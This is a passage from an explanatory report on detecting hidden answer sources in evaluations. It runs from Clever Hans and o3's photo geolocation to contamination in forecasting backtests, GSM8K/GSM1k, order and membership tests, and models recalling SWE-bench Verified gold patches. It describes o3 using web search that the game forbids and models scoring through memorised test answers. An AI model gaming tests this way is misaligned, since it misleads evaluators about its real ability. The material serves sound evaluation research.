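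The statistics against Postle were in some ways as striking as those against Potripper and NioNio. But in the online cases, players also had records linking suspicious accounts to insiders, and the companies eventually admitted that people had been able to see the cards. Postle's critics had no comparable records. The leading theory was that his phone received the cards from the production studio, but they could not show this. Logs of who had opened the live card data, together with the phone's own records, might have confirmed the theory or cleared him.

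## Blocking the suspected source: Clever Hans, photo location and forecasts of past events

Blocking a suspected side channel is the most direct way to find out whether a performance depends on it. Stones could have tested the theory about Postle's phone while he was still playing by secretly cutting off the card data for some of his sessions. If he relied on the data, he would have started misjudging hands in those sessions, and otherwise he would have played as before. The organisers in Zadar tried something similar on Borislav Ivanov by switching off the broadcast of his moves, though he may have known they suspected him. The best-known example of such a test involves the horse Clever Hans.

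### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited his horse Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans seemed able to add, read, name dates and recognise musical notes, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so an ordinary circus trick seemed unlikely. That September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no deliberate signals and ruled out unintentional signals of the kinds they knew. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, but the commission had not ruled out an unfamiliar kind of signal.

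Carl Stumpf, a psychologist on the commission, began a longer investigation in October, and his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes asking Hans the same kinds of question with and without somebody present who knew the answer. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. In other tests Hans wore large blinders, and the questioner stood either in or out of his sight.

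| Test | Correct with the channel open | Correct with the channel blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number while wearing blinders | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

These differences are so large that a z-score is unnecessary. Discomfort from the blinders can't explain the last row, because Hans wore them in both conditions.

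Pfungst used questions that nobody present could answer. This blocked every possible signal from the people around Hans, so he did not have to guess what the signal was. This was fortunate because Stumpf had expected a faint whisper and did not believe a horse could see movements that a circus manager had missed. The blinders later showed that the signal was visual.

Blocking the suspected source only partly can be very misleading. Hans named the right weekday for four of fourteen dates, but his keeper stood nearby and knew the answers. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans failed. The first blinders were also too small, and Hans kept trying to see round them. In 39 of 108 tests with these blinders, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72 percent of those correctly. When he definitely could not see the questioner,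 he answered only 24 percent correctly. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as blocked, which gives a success rate of 53 percent and makes sight seem unimportant.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question. He tested this by covering the horse's ears or closing his own nose and mouth, and Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he left a path for the sound, Hans got all 28 right. But Pfungst got correct answers even with the supposed sound blocked, and even when he did not think the question at all. Von Osten knew what result to expect in each trial, and his unconscious movements were probably producing it. Whoever runs a blocking test should therefore not know which trials are blocked, at least if they could influence the result.

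Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, they raised their heads a little, and he stopped. Hans responded accurately up to about three and a half metres from the questioner, did much worse between there and four and a half metres, and got nothing right at greater distances. Von Osten took part in most of these distance tests, believing they tested the horse's hearing.

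The most convincing evidence came from giving the signal deliberately. Lowering the head slightly started Hans tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When Pfungst told him to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. The blocking tests had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner, and these tests showed that Pfungst could control Hans's answer, right or wrong, through his posture.

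Pfungst later took the horse's place in a laboratory. He asked 25 people to concentrate on a number while he tapped with his hand, and all but two made the same kind of head movement, usually of less than a millimetre. None of them worked out what he was looking for. Von Osten may well, therefore, have been passing Hans the answers without knowing it, and Stumpf did not think he was a fraud.

### Photographs with false coordinates

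In April 2025, OpenAI's model o3 impressed many people by working out where photographs were taken from details such as plants and road signs. Some people suspected that it was reading the location from the image file's EXIF data, which cameras and phones often store and which can include GPS coordinates. The programmer Simon Willison doubted this because o3's first guess for one of his photos was about 200 miles off, though its second was right.

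Sam Patterson tested the suspicion more carefully. He is a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game that shows players a place in Google Street View and has them mark its location on a map. His rating was just below the game's top division. He played o3 over five rounds and narrowly lost. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 was closer in only two rounds but gained enough points in them to win. According to Patterson's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 named the right country every time and twice came within a few hundred metres.

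Patterson also put false GPS coordinates into the image files. This can reveal more than removing the coordinates, because a model that relies on false ones will go wrong in a predictable direction. When Patterson reminded o3 that it could read the coordinates, it replied that they pointed to suburban Bangkok, while the photo obviously showed a coffee-growing region in the Andes. This shows that o3 could locate the scene without correct coordinates, but not that it would ignore correct ones, since a model could easily use coordinates that fit the picture and reject those that don't. A false location a few miles from the true one would have been a harder test.

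Web search was another side channel in the match. GeoGuessr forbids players to look things up, but o3 searched the web in two rounds. In one, set in Austria, it read a web address on the back of a taxi and looked up the company's home town. Patterson reran both rounds without search, and o3's guesses were almost the same, so the search hardly mattered in this case. The critics were therefore right to suspect outside help, though they had picked the wrong source.

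Five rounds are too few to show whether o3 was better than Patterson, since two equally good players would each win such a match about half the time. But five rounds are enough to show that o3 was not just guessing. Even a guesser with a one-in-ten chance of naming each country would get all five right only once in 100,000 matches. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Hasnain, 2025) quotes Patterson's conclusion from about 20 rounds of testing that o3 played at his level or better, though more slowly. Even 20 rounds leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way on the share of rounds won.

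Neither the false coordinates nor the reruns test whether o3 had seen similar images of the same roads in training. Using unpublished photos is one way to block that channel. In June 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat gave 25 unpublished travel photos to 20 models, according to the online post *Saturday OSINT Special!* (2025). The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, an image search tool, and the rest did worse. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* uses 6,000 photos, enough for much more precise comparisons, but they come from a public collection that models may have seen in training.

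Asking a model to explain its guess cannot establish whether it had illicit access to the answer either. *GeoRC* (2026) compared models with champion GeoGuessr players on 500 scenes. The best models located the scenes about as well as the experts but were worse at explaining which details revealed the location. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence of illicit access.

### Predicting events that have already happened

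Scoring a forecast can mean waiting months or years for the event, so developers often test AI forecasters on past events, a practice called backtesting. They give the model a past date and ask about something that has happened since, hoping it will use only what people could have known on that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak.

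Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. Suppose that in 2025 a tester picks a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could know the answer only if it was "no". A model that knows when the test is taking place can deduce this answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, revealed their answers this way. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which they could already have confirmed any possible answer.

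Search engines are a bigger problem. Testers usually tell them to return only pages from before the chosen date, but websites update old pages without changing the date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter let through a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Google returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41 percent of 393 questions. The figure for DuckDuckGo was 55 percent.

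El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaked pages helped. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong hints or the answer. This difference overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because for each of the 93 questions, Google had returned at least one page with the answer.

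In a cleaner comparison, Tao, Li and Fan (2026, *ForecastGym*) saved web search results in September 2026, while the questions were still open, then repeated the searches with date filters after the outcomes were known. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts for 60 questions from each set of results.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
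| Tavily, repeated later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

Tavily, Exa and Serper are commercial search services. The 10 percent in the first row comes mostly from outcomes that were already clear when the searches were run and from false alarms by the AI model that checked for leaks. The improvement with Serper was too small to rule out chance. But a tester who saw only the score with Exa might have concluded that Gemini was a superhuman forecaster. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, scored 0.176 on the full set of questions.

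Not every backtest leaks this badly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI model flagged leaks in a forecasting system's search results, and that correcting for them changed the Brier score by no more than 0.001. However, a manual check of 502 search responses found that the model had caught 16 leaks and missed 9, so the correction may be too small. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds further safeguards, such as blocking the websites that announce the outcome.

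Even these measures would not stop a search engine from using present-day information to rank old pages, so its selection could hint at later events even if every page were old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid pandemic.

### What the model remembers

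A model's training data may also contain the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) discusses this problem in models that economists use to interpret central bank statements. A model trained on news from 2022 may correctly predict from a 2021 statement that inflation will rise by recalling the rise rather than by interpreting the statement.

Testers usually try to prevent a model from recalling the outcomes by asking only about events after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The stated cutoff is not always reliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the exact date of the meeting. They could not prove that its training data included later news, because in October newspapers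 were already discussing a possible meeting.

Even a vague memory can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that memory moves an honest forecast p some fraction w of the way towards the outcome y. The Brier score then becomes

$$(1-w)^2\,(p-y)^2.$$

Suppose a model would forecast 50 percent without leaked information, and the event happens. Its score would be 0.25. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 75 percent, the score falls to 0.0625, which is three quarters of the improvement that a forecast of 100 percent would bring.

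A common check for such memories is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can produce false positives. They asked five leading models only about events after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have seen any of the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these events, because their general knowledge was more up to date for those. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this legitimate advantage from leakage.

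They suggest looking for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff, because memorized outcomes stop there while general knowledge should go out of date gradually. Another option is to compare the model with one whose training ended before any of the events. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that looked suspicious on the simple check.

### Forecasts of the future

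Questions about future events avoid all these leaks. They work like Pfungst's questions to Hans, since nobody yet has the answer to pass on. The tester has to record the forecast while the outcome is still open. The main disadvantage is the wait for outcomes. Tao and colleagues reduce this problem by saving search results while questions are open, so that testers can later compare models on the same information. They rank only models released before the questions opened, because newer ones might have learned the outcomes in training. None of the models they tested forecast as well as the market.

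Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can match human forecasters by looking up their predictions, which is why Tao and colleagues hide market prices from the models. A model can also score well by luck, especially when many questions depend on one event. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model could have assumed that one candidate would win and answered every political question accordingly. It would have had a good chance of ranking first and about as good a chance of doing terribly.

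### What else a block removes

Turning off web search would stop leaks through search results, but it would also remove news that a forecaster may legitimately use. Without search results, Gemini scored 0.300 in Tao and colleagues' test, worse than answering 50 percent every time. With results saved while the questions were open, it scored 0.218. A tester who turned off the leaky Exa search might therefore see the score worsen from 0.080 to about 0.300 and attribute the whole difference to leaked answers. Roughly a third of that difference would come from losing legitimate news, although the comparison is inexact because the scores come from different numbers of questions. The same caution applies when testers block leaked pages and rerun questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research.

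Removing only the leaky pages can make a model look better than it is, even when the filter removes the answer. If a website has updated an old article with the outcome, a filter that discards the article also discards its original text. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original text might have misled an honest forecaster.

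## Has the model seen the questions? Fresh tests and order tests

Evaluators can switch off a model's web search, but they cannot remove what it learned from test questions in its training data. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with published answers, and developers train language models on text from much of the web. A model may therefore get a high score by recalling answers, even if nobody intended it to.

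### How the questions get in

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, lists several ways benchmark questions get into training data. Web pages quote the questions, some public datasets include them, and developers generate artificial training data from them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories and discussion forums. Filtering web pages for good writing can make the problem worse. *Gaperon* (2025) found that one common quality filter ranks benchmark questions very highly, so keeping only the top-ranked 5 percent of documents makes a leaked question about 20 times more common in the training data.

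Developers usually search their data for benchmark questions and delete what they find. The K2-Horizon team looked for any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in a benchmark. Matching documents made up at most 0.026 percent of any part of the data. In a collection of ten million documents, that would be 2,600 documents, enough to hold a 1,300-question test twice. The search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

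Sometimes the filtering fails. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

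### How much recall can raise a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but scores rose sharply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost nothing. These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 344 million parameters, and had practically no mathematical skill, whereas a stronger model could recall some answers and work out the rest.

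*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in larger models, using multiple-choice programming tasks whose answers depended on arbitrary facts that nobody could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Without the facts, the models scored about 25 percent, as expected from guessing among four options. Training on the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain.

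Schaeffer's models had memorised whole solutions token by token. Singh's had learned to connect a label with an answer, and the reworded tasks kept the label, so rewording old questions is only a partial check for recall.

### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored over 90 percent on it, and many people suspected that some had been trained on the questions. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a new test in the same style, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

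People wrote all the questions without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

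A harder test could also explain a drop in a model's score, so the researchers compared GSM1k with GSM8K. People shown one GSM1k problem mixed with four from GSM8K picked it out 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models between April and July 2024. The last column below shows the drop with differently worded instructions and worked examples from outside GSM8K.

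| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

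With the standard instructions, eight of the 63 models had drops with z-scores above 3. If no model had an advantage on the old test, the expected number would be about 0.09. The pattern within families is more convincing than the drops for individual models, many of which shrank when the instructions changed. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new questions, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly.

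The scores of the strongest models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, dropped little or not at all. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to filter the data for just one of its models.

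A small drop is also weak evidence that a strong model never saw the test. Suppose GPT-4o had memorised a random tenth of the GSM8K answers. It could already solve about 93 percent of such problems, so memorisation would raise its score by only about 0.7 points, less than the one-point standard deviation of the comparison. The same memorisation would raise Phi-2's score by about 5 points. GSM1k therefore shows that GPT-4o's skill was real, but provides little evidence about what was in its training data.

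Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, so recall explains only a small part of its original score.

### Was it memory of the old test?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how probable each model considered the text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. Models that found it more probable tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This is a modest link. (The paper's abstract calls the same number r², which would make the link much stronger.)

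Several models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in score but assigned relatively low probability to the old questions. It learned from artificial step-by-step solutions, which may have taught it the reasoning behind GSM8K without the wording. The Llemma models assigned high probability to GSM8K, but their scores hardly dropped, and their published training data contained only a handful of its questions. Developers may also have collected training problems similar to GSM8K, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release. Either could produce a drop without any leaked question.

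Contamination can mislead research on training methods as well as comparisons between models. Some studies had reported that the Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when researchers rewarded them for random or wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that such gains seldom appeared in other models, and that Qwen2.5's training data had probably included the public tests used to measure the gains. The researchers built a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, so no model can have seen them. A program like this can supply unlimited problems, but they cover a much narrower range than problems people write.

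### When the fresh copy is too similar

A fresh test can miss contamination because it closely resembles the old one. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words, which they call semantic duplicates. Olmo 3's training data contained at least one semantic duplicate for 76 percent of the programming problems in the CodeForces test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates they found.

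They then trained three models on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. On the other half, which the models had not seen in any form, they scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the rewritten puzzles. Training on GSM8K might raise scores on GSM1k in the same way, so that a model's score doesn't drop between the two tests.

The effect may well be smaller in ordinary training. Each rewritten question appeared four times per 10,000 training examples, a rate estimated from MBPP, a simple programming test with many natural duplicates. The researchers also rewrote 125 questions at once, so 5 percent of the training examples came from the same small test.

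It is also debatable whether this counts as contamination, since a student who practises on similar problems has not cheated. But the score is misleading if readers take it as a sign of broader ability, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of MuSR did not improve its score on another set of mysteries, though its score there was close to chance anyway. But training it on duplicates of MBPP raised its score on a different programming test from 55 to 67 percent, so at least some of what it learned was more general.

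### Does the model prefer the published order?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that needs neither new questions nor access to the training data. Benchmark questions often have no natural order, but everyone who downloads the file gets them in the same order. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole file. If the model trained on the file, the end of one question helps it predict the start of the next, so the published order becomes more probable than other orders.

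Suppose a tester shuffles the questions m times and ranks all m + 1 orders, including the published one, by their probability under the model. If the published order was random to begin with and the model never saw it, it is just another shuffle. It is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so its chance of finishing in the top k is k/(m + 1). If b shuffles are more probable than the published order, that order ranks b + 1, and the p-value is

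$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If the model assigns a higher probability to two of 99 shuffles than to the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. A model that never saw the file would produce a result at least this extreme three times in 100. If no shuffle is more probable, p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give. A tester who flags every model with a p of 0.01 will wrongly flag at most 1 percent of clean models. To match the strictness of a z-score of 5, the tester would need about 3.5 million shuffles.

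Oren and colleagues found a cheaper way to get very small p-values. They split the file into r blocks, usually 50, and shuffle the questions within each one. For each block, they take the logarithm of the published order's probability and subtract the average logarithm for the shuffles. If the model never saw the file, these differences should average zero. They test this with

$$t = \frac{\text{average difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}/\sqrt{r}}$$

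A small but consistent preference across many blocks gives a high t and therefore a low p-value.

To find out how many times a test set must appear in the training data before the test detects it, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. The test did not detect any of the three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For the seven that appeared at least ten times, every p-value was below 1 in 50 billion. A second experiment used one to seven copies, and the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became reliable at around four.

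They then tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. For GSM8K, Mistral 7B had a p-value of 0.51, even though the Mistral family generally did worse on GSM1k. The results are compatible, because the order test detects only copies of the file in its published order. It would miss questions scattered across different web pages, paraphrases, and similar problems from other sources. (Mistral 7B's own drop on GSM1k, 2.7 points, was also small enough to be chance.)

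The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a science test. Even without any contamination, 31 such comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 3 percent of the time, so this result is suggestive at best.

The guarantee against false positives fails if the published order is not arbitrary. If questions on the same topic are grouped together, each may help a model predict the next, even if the model has never seen them. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, a collection of 57 exams. On 14 exams, the test flagged models that could not have trained on the questions, because the models were older than MMLU or had trained only on medical papers. Later results also need to be checked against models that could not have seen the questions. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to open models on multilingual benchmarks and flagged all but one of the models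 at the 0.001 level. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, which could by itself lead models to assign the published order a higher probability. The one model that passed is some evidence against this explanation.

### Was this text in the training data?

A membership test tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether it trained on a particular text. The simplest version uses the average loss per token,

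$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t. A low loss means that the model found the text easy to predict, perhaps because it had seen it. But some texts are easy for any model. Other versions therefore compare the loss with that of a second model, or with how well ordinary software compresses the text. Another looks only at the least probable tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few big surprises.

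Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Several early studies reported values above 0.7, but they took the training texts from before the model's cutoff date and the unseen texts from after it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, checked whether this difference in dates explained the high values. The results below are for Wikipedia articles and a model with 12 billion parameters.

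| Method | AUC, both groups from the same period | AUC, unseen articles newer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Loss compared with a second model | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Loss compared with compression | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Least probable tokens | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Once the texts being compared came from the same period, the methods did little better than guessing. Newer articles contain new names and topics, so the tests had mostly been distinguishing old texts from new ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed this kind of flaw by showing that simple classifiers could tell a model's training texts from other texts without using the model at all.

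Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Developers typically train a large model on each text only about once, which leaves little trace, and unseen texts share many phrases with the training data anyway. Paraphrasing defeats the tests almost completely. When the researchers replaced 5 percent of the tokens in training texts with similar ones, a threshold that flagged 10 percent of unseen texts flagged only 2 to 8 percent of the altered ones, so the altered texts scored as less familiar than texts the model had never seen.

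Methods that use more resources do somewhat better. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many extra models for comparison. Their method worked on models of up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership tests succeed only when they pool many documents.

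Pooling suits benchmarks, which contain hundreds or thousands of questions. If training shifts the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, 1,000 independent questions give a z-score of about 3.2. But a difference in date or style that shifts the average by the same amount gives the same z-score, so pooling makes matching the texts even more important.

Both order tests and membership tests need a model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. The tests also rely on signals that later training on human feedback erases, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models. Word-for-word recall, such as reproducing a published code fix, is much clearer evidence, but a model may have seen a text without being able to recite it.

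### Keeping the questions out

Benchmark authors can help prevent contamination by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, has one in every task, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on a file that included it.

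*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers look for them. They don't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. They also fail when somebody copies a question to a forum without the string, so a model that cannot reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions.

A held-out test gives stronger protection because its creators never publish the questions. GSM1k began as one, though its creators promised to release it by June 2025. Even before then, they had to send the questions to outside companies to test those companies' models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept some extra ones back in case they did.

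Keeping a test private does not protect it if its source material is public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private medical test based on published case reports. A model that trained on the reports may recall the diagnosis without having seen the question. The paper lists five routes by which information about the answers can reach a model, and a held-out test blocks only one. It cannot stop a model from looking up answers during the test. Whether a model does this can vary from run to run, so evaluators have to check every run.

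## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test whose answers were public

Models tested on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, may have seen the answers in training. For a time, they could also find the answers in the test environment.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. In each case, somebody reported the problem and the project's developers fixed it. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others that everything else still works. The developers' fix, called the gold patch, is public.

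When *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the original, larger set of problems, the model Claude 2 solved 1.96 percent of them. Some of the problems were unfair. In one example from OpenAI, a hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept the 500 that make up the Verified set.

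### Flaws in the hard problems

Progress had slowed by early 2026, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the problems.

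Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests use a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. Other tests check for extra features. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, once fixed three faults together, and the tests cover all three even though the problem description covers only one.

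The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside information, an honest model could score at most 83.6 percent, so a slowdown around 80 percent is not surprising. The 59.4 percent rate applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and flaws are presumably much rarer among the rest. In a small review by METR (2026), project maintainers found that the automatic grader had rejected valid fixes for only 1 of 27 problems.

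### Solving a problem that skill cannot solve

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. The problem's hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which Django introduced in version 4.1 and which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the code it had been given was a development version of 4.1, perhaps from before the change, and decided to add the setting itself.

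A correct answer is usually weak evidence of prior exposure, because a skilled model would get it right anyway. A correct answer to an unfair problem like this one can be stronger evidence, because skill helps much less. A good programmer might work out that Django needed such a setting, but not what its developers would call it. Suppose one honest solver in 100 would pick that name, compared with half of the models that had read about it. Passing the test would then have a Bayes factor of 50 in favour of exposure.

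The other 30 successes may not all be as strong evidence that the model had seen the fix. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and a model might well choose it without having seen the fix. o3 may also have occasionally solved problems that it didn't solve consistently.

To interpret such successes, evaluators need to know how often models guess missing details. SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test of the same kind, offers some evidence. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) examined 27 of its problems whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repairs, every system they tried failed the same 18. In one, the tests required an application to be named "Sample", but the instructions led models to write "Sample.app". After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. Strong models therefore often fail to guess what a hidden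 test requires. The sample probably overstates how often, because the researchers found some of the flawed problems by looking at where strong models failed.

The Django example also shows only that GPT-5.2 had learned about a later version of Django, perhaps from its release notes. The model could have done so without seeing the benchmark or the gold patch. A human developer who had used Django 4.1 would have had the same advantage.

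### Questioning models about the gold patch

OpenAI then tested three models for exposure: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and could write the opening words of the model's answer. After every turn, a judge model graded how much new information about the problem the reply contained, from "none" to "strong".

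GPT-5 knew the answers, as von Osten did when he questioned Hans, so its questions might have revealed them. OpenAI had a second judge model check the strong cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

In the clearest example, Gemini reproduced the developers' change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the exact line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2-Chat was given part of a sentence about what should happen when the username is missing, and it produced the condition the developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.

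The example from Claude is weaker. Claude named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment word for word, along with the code below it. But the gold patch had deleted that comment and code, so Claude had recalled the old version, which every model receives during the test. This shows that Claude knew the project, but not that it had seen the fix.

The probe proves that models had seen some of the material, since programming skill can't produce the right line numbers from an identification number. But OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems gave strong results. Even a full count would not show how much the scores depended on exposure, because a model might have solved a problem without the patch it can recite, or benefited from seeing a patch it can't recite.

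OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test rather than better programming, and stopped reporting them. This is plausible for the last few percentage points. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 nearly impossible problems by recall, they would account for 6.2 points of its score, about as much as the field gained in six months. Those problems would not explain the rest of a score near 80 percent, although recall may also have helped with fair problems.

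### How much did familiarity help?

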